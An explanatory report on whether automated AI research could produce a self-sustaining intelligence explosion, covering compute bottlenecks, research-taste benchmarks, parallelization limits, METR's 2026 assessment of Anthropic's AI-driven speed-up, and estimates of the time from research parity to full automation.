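If labour and experiment compute are strict complements, each experiment needs a fixed amount of labour, so additional researchers have nothing to do without more compute. They can make up for most of the experiments they lack the compute to run if the two inputs are strong substitutes, by thinking harder about the ones they do run. The law of motion raises research effort to the power λ, so if λ is 0.6, ten times the effort makes progress about four times as fast.

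The value of 0.7 is the manufacturing estimate that Erdil and Barnett cited. At any elasticity below 1, labour's weight falls as labour becomes plentiful, which limits how long progress can accelerate. Suppose σ is 0.7, each doubling of software doubles AI labour, and the returns to all inputs are 2.4, as in Forethought's median case. Acceleration ends when labour's weight drops below 1/2.4, or 42%, which happens after software has improved only 2.2-fold. With returns of 4, it ends after a 13-fold improvement, close to Erdil and Barnett's order of magnitude. If automation immediately multiplied labour a hundredfold, labour's weight would fall to 12% at once, and progress would jump and then slow.

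Small differences in the elasticity σ have large effects. Unlimited labour can raise research effort 5-fold if σ is 0.7, 16-fold if it is 0.8 and 512-fold if it is 0.9. We can't determine from a figure for factories which of these values applies to AI research.

### Estimates from company spending

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI companies themselves. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of headcount, wages, GPU rental prices and training compute. They measured how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

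The first model's inputs are labour and raw compute. Compute became much cheaper and the companies used much more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second model's inputs are labour and near-frontier experiments, whose size has to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. This gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that labour and experiments are strict complements.

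The answer changes because the models make different assumptions about whether experiments became cheaper. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. An experiment of fixed size now costs a tenth as much, but one that has to keep up with the largest runs costs ten times as much. Meanwhile, the company spends a growing share of its budget on experiments. If experiments are a fixed size, the company is replacing researchers with cheaper compute. If they have to grow with the largest runs, it is paying for more expensive experiments because its researchers can't make progress without them.

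If σ is above 1, labour's weight rises towards 100% as the AI workforce grows. The returns to labour then approach the returns to all inputs, so in Forethought's model they would approach 2.4 instead of staying at 1.2. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that growth can become explosive only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this condition fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could cause explosive growth.

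Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and every year, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so one of the two inputs the second model is meant to compare does not vary. The first model has better data, but controlling for the size of training runs completely changed its estimate, which should not have happened if the model were correct. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are guesses from job postings and salary websites.

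Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They think the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they find it unclear whether experiments must grow this fast.

### Smaller and cheaper experiments

Davidson replies to Erdil and Barnett that a company with a fixed stock of chips could still increase the amount of useful experimentation it does. Researchers could run smaller experiments, better algorithms could reduce the compute each experiment needs, and more capable AIs could choose experiments better.

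A company that can learn from experiments at a thousandth of the size of its largest runs, instead of a hundredth, can run ten times as many. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and that more research could plausibly improve the methods. But this gain comes only once, and in Whitfill and Wu's second model, shrinking experiments by any fixed factor doesn't affect whether growth becomes explosive. To keep up with an AI workforce that keeps doubling, a company would have to learn from ever smaller fractions of its largest runs. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, which suggests that such small experiments could show which design is better but not by how much.

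If training efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. This weakens the argument that compute will limit research, but by less than it seems, because efficiency was also rising in the years that the estimates of r come from. Those estimates count physical compute as effort, so the measured returns already include the benefit of more efficient experiments. If labour and compute have equal exponents, adding that benefit again would count it twice.

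The argument matters more if labour and compute are complements. Efficiency gains would then increase the effective supply of experiments along with the supply of AI labour, and there would be no ceiling. Whether this works again depends on the scale of the experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms raise the effective compute of the largest training runs by as much as that of experiments. A company that has to test ideas near the frontier could therefore run no more tests than before. To run more, it would have to keep testing at last year's level of capability and hope that the results carried over.

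### Better choice of experiments

The best evidence on whether AIs can choose experiments well comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). To keep coding skill from affecting the result, the model under test designs experiments and interprets their outcomes, while a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each of the eight tasks comes with one H100 GPU, a budget of 40 GPU-hours and a time limit of 120 hours. In a sample task that Jaffe and Sherburn published but did not use, the goal is to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

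A model's compute multiplier is the compute the baseline needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is equivalent to matching in about 17 GPU-hours what the best expert achieved in 40. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

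These results support Davidson's third reply. Even if labour and compute were strict complements, AIs that got 2.3 times as much out of each GPU-hour would make progress as if they had 2.3 times as many chips. Models are also getting better at predicting results, which can make some experiments unnecessary. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows.

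Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking can replace compute. They modified the program around Claude Opus 5.0 so that the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This made the model an estimated 1.38 times as compute-efficient and raised total cost by 53%. The experiment tests substitution more directly than data on company spending does, but the interval for the efficiency estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

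The compute multiplier measures how quickly a model reaches a score that an expert also reached. Models' scores with the full 40 GPU-hours have improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, and found no newly invented components. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not have required invention, or 40 GPU-hours may not have been enough for it.

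Models still waste compute in ways that good researchers avoid. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. But an average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an average human run, so the models might have done better with equal spending.

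Most real research lacks TasteVal's quick and reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by half or slightly more, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The models also did not have to choose which problem to work on. Because every experiment fits on one GPU, TasteVal doesn't test whether AIs would be equally good at predicting what will work in the largest training runs, where compute is most likely to limit progress.

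Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what their trend would imply if it also held at that scale, and they call the results naive extrapolations. In the *AI Futures Model*, better research taste alone can make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. This happens in 51% of simulations with the original assumptions and in 88% with the TasteVal trend. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the trend makes progress self-sustaining under most of their assumptions about returns to researcher quality if no research spending goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to people, as the public estimates suggest it recently did, and experiments take more than about 30%, progress is not self-sustaining under any of those assumptions.

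### Waiting for results

Even with plenty of compute and well-chosen experiments, a company would still face delays because some steps can't start until others finish. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent worked on a model architecture for several weeks and spent about 90% of that time waiting in a queue or for training to finish. If the agent had done all its thinking and coding instantly, the project would have been only about 1.1 times as fast. More chips would have shortened the queue but not necessarily the training. This was one agent working on one problem, so the proportion could be quite different elsewhere.

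The longest wait is for a full training run, which can take three months or more. If automation made software progress ten times as fast, training efficiency would double about every 14 days instead of every 4.5 months. Efficiency would then rise about 100-fold during a three-month run, so the model would be obsolete before it was finished.

The company would do better to start later and train for less time with newer methods. If efficiency grows steadily and a run can't adopt new methods once it has started, the best run length is the doubling time of efficiency divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 20 days here. A 20-day run would produce a model with about eight times the effective compute of a three-month run that ended on the same day. Each model would get less than a quarter as much chip time as before, but better software would make up for that in about a month at the new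 pace.

On this calculation, long training runs delay progress by weeks but do not stop it from accelerating, as long as the company can keep shortening the runs. Chan and colleagues mention shorter training and further post-training of existing models as possible workarounds, but say it is unclear how far either can go.

### Limits on working in parallel

If each step takes a fixed time, a company can still try to take more steps at once. Standard growth models include a penalty for this in λ, but they assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this assumption implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes.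 They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort anyone can use productively at one time. The limit depends on "parallelization technology", the tools and methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example. Effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the limit.

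If the limit rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the standard results hold. If it rises more slowly, it eventually replaces the workforce in the growth equation. In a simplified version, suppose r is 1.4 and each doubling of software raises the limit by p doublings. Progress still accelerates if p is above 1/1.4, or about 0.71, though more slowly than without the limit. If p is exactly 1/1.4, automation can raise the growth rate but can't make it keep rising. An r above 1 is therefore necessary for acceleration in Trammell's model, but it may not be enough.

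Researchers have barely studied how fast this limit rises for AI research. AIs may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and read one another's code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But copies of the same model share biases, so a million of them might propose many of the same experiments. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

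Current agents do seem to repeat themselves. *Does AI speed up research?* estimates that in March 2026 agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of an expert's work, but that running an agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth. It compares the agent to a robot that can pick only the lowest apples on a tree. This suggests that the agents are limited by their ability, and better models might remove that limit without any progress in coordination.

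Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period helps distinguish the effect of duplicated work from the effect of the problem getting harder. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit rises.

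### The interval between rounds of improvement

Ord focuses on the generation time of the feedback loop, which is the time from one improvement in AI to the next one it helps produce. Redesigning the scaffolding around a model can take seconds, improving pre-training takes months, and replacing the current method of making chips could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same.

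In Ord's model, capability rises in finite steps. If there is a minimum interval between steps, only a limited number can happen in a finite time, so capability can't become infinite. Larger steps can still make growth faster than exponential, but infinite growth would require the interval to keep shrinking.

Suppose each round doubles software efficiency, the first round takes three months, and every later round is 10% shorter than the last. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into 30 months. If every round must take at least two weeks, the acceleration ends after 18 rounds, or a little over 25 months. Software is by then about 260,000 times as efficient as at the start, and its efficiency keeps doubling every two weeks until it approaches its limits.

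Ord finds it quite plausible that growth would accelerate while automation shortened the interval, then continue at a very fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. Such growth could be dangerous even without the acceleration, because a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at the human pace into each year. Since the top speed depends on how short the interval can get, Ord suggests that governments consider requiring leading companies to report their current generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning.

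## How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

People outside AI companies usually have to rely on what the companies publish to judge how much AI speeds up research. But according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

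METR called this access "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic also shared its analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

### The benchmark estimate

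METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in the past year as it would have made in two years at its old pace.

| Comparison with the earlier pace | Speed-up |
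|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement from all the evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would be unsurprising) |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the later increase, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, 1.4 may be closer to the truth for Anthropic too.

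The estimate also depends on unreleased models: adding recent internal ones raised it from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic report, to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. A single jump might come from one good idea or one unusually large model and never happen again, whereas a steeper trend suggests that something is speeding up the research itself.

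METR's data rule out a jump with no change in the trend, but they fit a jump followed by faster progress quite well. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The commenter did this informally, with help from an AI model, and left out the Sonnet models, but the graph shows that so few data points can fit more than one explanation.

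All these figures come from well-specified tasks with clear answers. METR is uncertain how well they reflect broader real-world ability, and Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve on some of the benchmarks.

Even the lower estimates surprised some forecasters. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts less than three months earlier, and the most aggressive gave less than a 4% chance that the speed-up would reach 1.7 by November.

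### AI's share of the acceleration

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in the autumn of 2026. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 times the historical rate, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7 as the AI-driven speed-up. By the same calculation, the pace without AI would now be about 1.2 times the historical rate.

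Outsiders can partly check the benchmark trend but not its cause. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, along with important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is also secret. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain about it.

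Bot Mutiny reports two other limitations. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. Moving experiment compute towards capabilities could speed up progress without any help from AI, so the missing check makes the 80% harder to judge. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

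### Anthropic's position on its own threshold

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

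The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing US companies make before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic amended the filing on November 10 to say that it had met the threshold, but based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Under the policy, a doubling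 that the company merely expects is enough, so the announcement is not independent confirmation that AI had already doubled the pace.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour speed-up

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra estimates this multiplier by working backwards from the speedup in capabilities progress to the speedup in software progress, and then to the increase in labour.

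The first part of the calculation assumes that a steady rise in the benchmark index corresponds to steady proportional growth in effective compute. It also assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so software had to supply all of the extra growth. If software previously supplied half the growth and chips the other half, doubling the total growth rate requires software to progress three times as fast. If software supplied two thirds, it has to progress 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

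The second part assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that experiment compute did not speed up. Software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so a software speed-up of 2 to 3 requires a labour speed-up of 4 to 9. The table applies the same method to other overall speed-ups, assuming that software supplied between half and two thirds of the earlier growth.

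| Overall speed-up caused by AI | Software speed-up | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

The first row roughly follows from the 1.4 figure for all developers, if AI caused 80% of that increase. METR's range of plausible overall speed-ups therefore includes both a doubling of researchers' work and a twentyfold increase.

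Other assumptions about compute also change the answer. With Kwa's weight of 0.55 on labour, a software speed-up of 2 to 3 needs a labour speed-up of only 3.5 to 7.4. If labour and compute are mild complements, with the elasticity of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett took from manufacturing, the same software speed-up needs a labour speed-up of 5 to 26.

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, and companies are not hiring people any faster to compensate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months at that pace, the labour speed-up must be about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

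That allowance may be too small. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year, and the returns to labour and compute together are 1. After six months at twice the old pace, software is about 1.7 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and keeping up that pace takes a labour speed-up of 12 instead of 4. At three times the old pace, it takes 81 instead of 9. A labour speed-up of 10 is therefore hard to reconcile with six months at the upper end of Cotra's range. Either the acceleration was smaller or more recent, or the returns are well above 1, meaning that ideas have been getting harder to find more slowly than this calculation assumes.

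### What researchers report about themselves

Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models now speed them up about twelvefold, which Cotra notes is a good fit with the inferred figure of 10. But they may not mean a labour speed-up. A researcher whose code gets written 12 times as fast might say "12x", even if coding used to take only half the working day. In Kwa's model, the labour speed-up would then be 12^0.5, or about 3.5.

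An earlier survey, which suggested that Mythos had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive, had the same problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. It also asks Anthropic to give its own, precisely defined estimate of the labour speed-up, and to say so if it doesn't consider such surveys very meaningful.

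METR (2026) had similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. Anthropic used the survey to argue that the risk from automated research was low, so the weaknesses of self-reports don't always favour the view that AI is speeding up research a lot.

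Experiments could avoid these problems by comparing how long people take with and without AI. METR's first experiment found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower between February and June 2025. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its results were unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers gain the most from AI, the experiment underestimates the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. It also could not reliably measure how long people spent on tasks when they ran several AI agents at once.

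Kwa used the amount of code that Anthropic merges to estimate how much AI speeds up labour, so the estimate does not depend on memory or volunteers. If a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, every model Kwa considered implies that coding agents alone speed up labour by a factor of more than 2. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

These methods give stronger evidence for a speed-up of more than 2x at Anthropic than for one of 10x or 12x. The higher figures come from informal reports and from an inference whose inputs are mostly secret.

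### Work that AI can do by itself

Researchers can also measure how much of the work AI can do without help. Anthropic tracks the percentage of its research tasks at each level of automation, and Lifland and colleagues have extrapolated the trend. Anthropic's description of the work that people still do is more helpful for interpreting that trend. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment. In engineering, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Claude is much worse than people at using judgement to choose goals. This gap between implementing and choosing could keep a company past parity but short of full automation.

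METR similarly found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". A company can therefore go twice as fast mainly because AI helps its researchers, even if AI does little important research alone.

Outside tests are becoming less useful for finding the upper limit of AI's abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including research tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not determine an upper limit from the results. The model still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate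 research projects lasting several weeks.

In METR's November 20 update on the capabilities of public models, Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly. But the acceleration at Anthropic is clearest when its unreleased models are included, so tests of public models alone may show it late.

### Whether the feedback could sustain itself

A company that progresses twice as fast with help from AI may still slow down if its human workforce and compute stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues judge whether the feedback would sustain itself by multiplying three quantities: r for all inputs together, how much research productivity rises with capability, and how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

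Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and use 6.5 for the effect of algorithmic efficiency on it, so making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points, and doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5. If x is the proportional increase in research productivity for each point of capability, the condition is:

1 × 6.5 × x > 1

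This requires x to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that x has averaged about 9% since coding agents came out. Multiplying that by 6.5 gives about 0.6, which means a doubling of algorithmic efficiency would raise research productivity only about 1.5-fold. Maintaining the pace would take a twofold rise.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out that x has been increasing. In a separate note published by METR, two of them describe the calibration as very loose and "meant to be a first draft". They say the most uncertain relationship in the model is the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress.

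The paper came out in September, before METR published its assessment, so we can repeat the calculation with the later figures. According to dprkay, the trend in METR's graph is about 29 points a year. If a point on Anthropic's index is equivalent to one on Epoch's, and the labour speed-up rose from a factor of 1 (no speed-up) to Cotra's 10 over the year, then it grew by about 8% per point, or 9% using the staff's own figure of 12. To average 15% per point over 29 points, research productivity would have had to rise almost 60-fold.

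The average may not reflect a recent increase, though, and the condition depends on the current value. Lifland and colleagues consider an overall speed-up of 1.2 from AI in May 2026. By Cotra's method, with software supplying half the growth, this corresponds to a labour speed-up of about 2. If the labour speed-up rose from 2 to 10 in the following six months, it would grow by about 12% per point. If AI had given no speed-up in May, growth to the same level would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

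In these figures, a labour speed-up counts as an equal rise in research productivity, which overstates the gain if compute limits research. In Cotra's model, a tenfold labour speed-up raises total research effort only about 3.2-fold. Applying this relationship gives 4% per point over the whole year and about 6% per point over the last six months, starting from a labour speed-up of 2, both well below 15%.

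The threshold could also be lower than 15%. If r were 2, it would be about 8%. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson argues that some of the recent acceleration came from AI progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from greater research effort. That would mean r is higher than people had thought. The less of the acceleration one attributes to AI, the higher one's estimate of r should be, because something else must explain the speedup.

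Davidson raised his estimate of the link from capability to labour the most, because a moderate rise in the index came with a large rise in useful work. He changed his estimate of the link from labour to total research effort less. Research sped up even though compute growth did not, which is evidence against the view that a lack of compute cancels any gain in labour. But compute could still become the bottleneck later, and the evidence doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve if training runs stopped growing. Davidson considers the assessment moderate evidence for self-sustaining acceleration, but thinks it "could go either way".

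The November evidence therefore makes it more likely that the loop is close to the threshold, but does not show that it has crossed it. With r at 1, most of these calculations stay below 15%. Crossing the threshold requires either an unusually steep recent rise in the labour speed-up, or higher returns to research combined with little limitation from compute. Cotra's extrapolation of the recent acceleration to superintelligence within about a year assumes that the gains keep compounding, which these data do not settle.

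A loop strong enough to accelerate AI research might not accelerate everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. Evidence from well-specified tasks is mostly about narrow capabilities.

### Figures that companies could publish

Companies already have much of the data that would narrow these ranges. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies, because r depends directly on it. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year while research effort tripled, r is about 2.1 and the 15% threshold falls to about 7%. That is below the 9% they estimated as the average since coding agents came out. The threshold would fall by less if the faster growth also meant that each doubling of efficiency had added fewer points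 of capability.

They also request a breakdown of research spending, which would give better weights for labour and compute than the equal weights Cotra used. Third, they request direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced. An independent count would help test METR's guess of 80%.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose measures ranging from headcounts to randomised comparisons of people and AIs. Of these, figures on how researchers spend their time would be particularly helpful for interpreting a claim like "12x", because they would show how much of the previous working day the speed-up applies to.

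Better surveys would be cheap by comparison. METR recommends larger samples, different framing and finer answer options. A company could also ask the same people the same questions every few months. If respondents exaggerate by a constant factor, the growth in their answers would still be informative, because the condition for acceleration depends on growth per point of capability.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to getting the most important figures. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues put first are among the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. A growth rate reveals less than the methods behind it, but competitors could still learn from it how much there is to find. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the unredacted assessment, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

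## Estimating the time from parity to full automation

The time from parity to full automation depends on how much progress separates the two and how fast AI-assisted research makes that progress. Forecasters often measure the gap in years of progress at a reference rate, such as the rate at which people would improve AI software with no help from AI. Let G be the gap in those years, x the distance a company has already covered, and s(x) its speed-up at that point. The calendar time is then:

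T = ∫ dx / s(x), from x = 0 to x = G

In other words, one cuts the gap into small steps, divides each step by the speed-up at that point, and adds up the results.

If the speed-up stays at 2, a four-year gap takes two years. Suppose instead that it rises exponentially from 2 to 10, so that each further year of progress multiplies it by about 1.5. The sum is then:

T = 4 / ln(10/2) × (1/2 − 1/10) ≈ 1 year

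| Gap, in years at the reference rate | Speed-up | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Constant at 2 | 2 years |
| 4 | Rises from 2 to 10 | 1 year |
| 8 | Constant at 2 | 4 years |
| 8 | Rises from 2 to 10, half as steeply | 2 years |
| 8 | Rises from 2 to 50, as steeply as before | 1.2 years |

Doubling the gap doubles the calendar time if the speed-up still ends at 10. If the speed-up instead keeps climbing past 10 at the old rate, the extra four years of progress take only about ten weeks.

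The time from parity to full automation depends more on the research speed-up near parity than on the speed-up at the end, because early progress takes longer. In the one-year example, the first two years of progress take about eight months and the last two take less than four. Doubling the initial speed-up to 4 would shorten the total by about four months, whereas doubling the final one to 20 would shorten it by two and a half.

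If the gap is measured in years of software progress, the wait is estimated by dividing it by the software speed-up rather than the labour speed-up. For Anthropic in late 2026, Cotra inferred a labour speed-up of about 10 and a software speed-up of 2 to 3, so dividing by the labour speed-up would underestimate the wait by a factor of three to five.

### Distance in effective compute

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the task and could make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson measured the gap by how much more effective compute the second AI would need for training than the first. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude (10,000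 times as much), with a plausible range of one to eight orders of magnitude.

With human investment alone, Davidson expected the effective compute of the largest training run to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, slowing to 0.4 once companies could no longer claim a larger share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5, closing the gap would take eight years. A fuller economic model with more bottlenecks raised this estimate to about 12 years, and letting AI help with research and the wider economy cut it to about 5.

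Those figures are for tasks across the whole economy. Davidson also ran the model many times with different assumptions and reported results for software and hardware research alone. Going from 20% to 100% of those research tasks took a median of 4.3 years, and 80% of the runs fell between 1.6 and 14.6 years. After allowing for sudden jumps in ability and for delays that the model leaves out, Davidson's own median estimate was 5 years, with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years.

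The period from parity to full automation should fall within Davidson's interval, because AI that can do only a fifth of research tasks is unlikely to have reached parity. Davidson's figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a direct estimate. AI also seems to have passed the interval's starting point already. METR guesses that AI could do 25 to 50% of the work of AI research by January 2026, and considers automation before 2025 minimal. If AI crossed 20% during 2025, Davidson's median of five years would end around 2030.

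The main weakness is the figure of 10,000, which nobody has been able to measure. An earlier post about a draft of the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives evidence for both smaller and larger gaps. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If chimpanzees could not do 20% of human cognitive tasks even with the best training, tripling a model's size, which would take about ten times the training compute, might be enough to cross the whole gap. But this argument treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI is much better at some things than at others. Even among language benchmarks, Davidson expected some to take about 10,000 times as much training compute to solve as others, and real economic tasks vary more than benchmarks do.

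Effective compute has also grown faster than Davidson's simple calculation assumed. If algorithmic efficiency and training compute each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. It would then grow by four orders of magnitude in a little over four years instead of eight, not counting any further speed-up from AI.

The result also depends on how hard full automation is overall. Davidson's median requirement for AI that could do every cognitive task was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. Lowering it to 10^31 raised the probability of crossing the gap for the whole economy within a year from about 25% to 40%. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap below it, and companies could cross more of that gap just by spending more on training.

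### Years of work by people alone

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the gap directly in years, without converting compute to ability. For the AI 2027 scenario, they imagined a company that has built a superhuman coder but can't use it in research. The company keeps the same researchers and hardware, and can't train any model with more compute than it used to train the coder. They then asked how long its researchers would need to build a superhuman AI researcher, and divided the answer into four cases.

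| What the superhuman coder still lacks | Probability | Years needed by people alone (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 |
| Skills that new training tasks could teach with no more compute | 25% | 2 (1 to 4) |
| Skills that take much more compute to train | 30% | About 5 (2 to 15) |
| Something that requires a scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | About 5 (2 to 15) |

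They summarised the three cases with a real gap as a median of 4 years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10.

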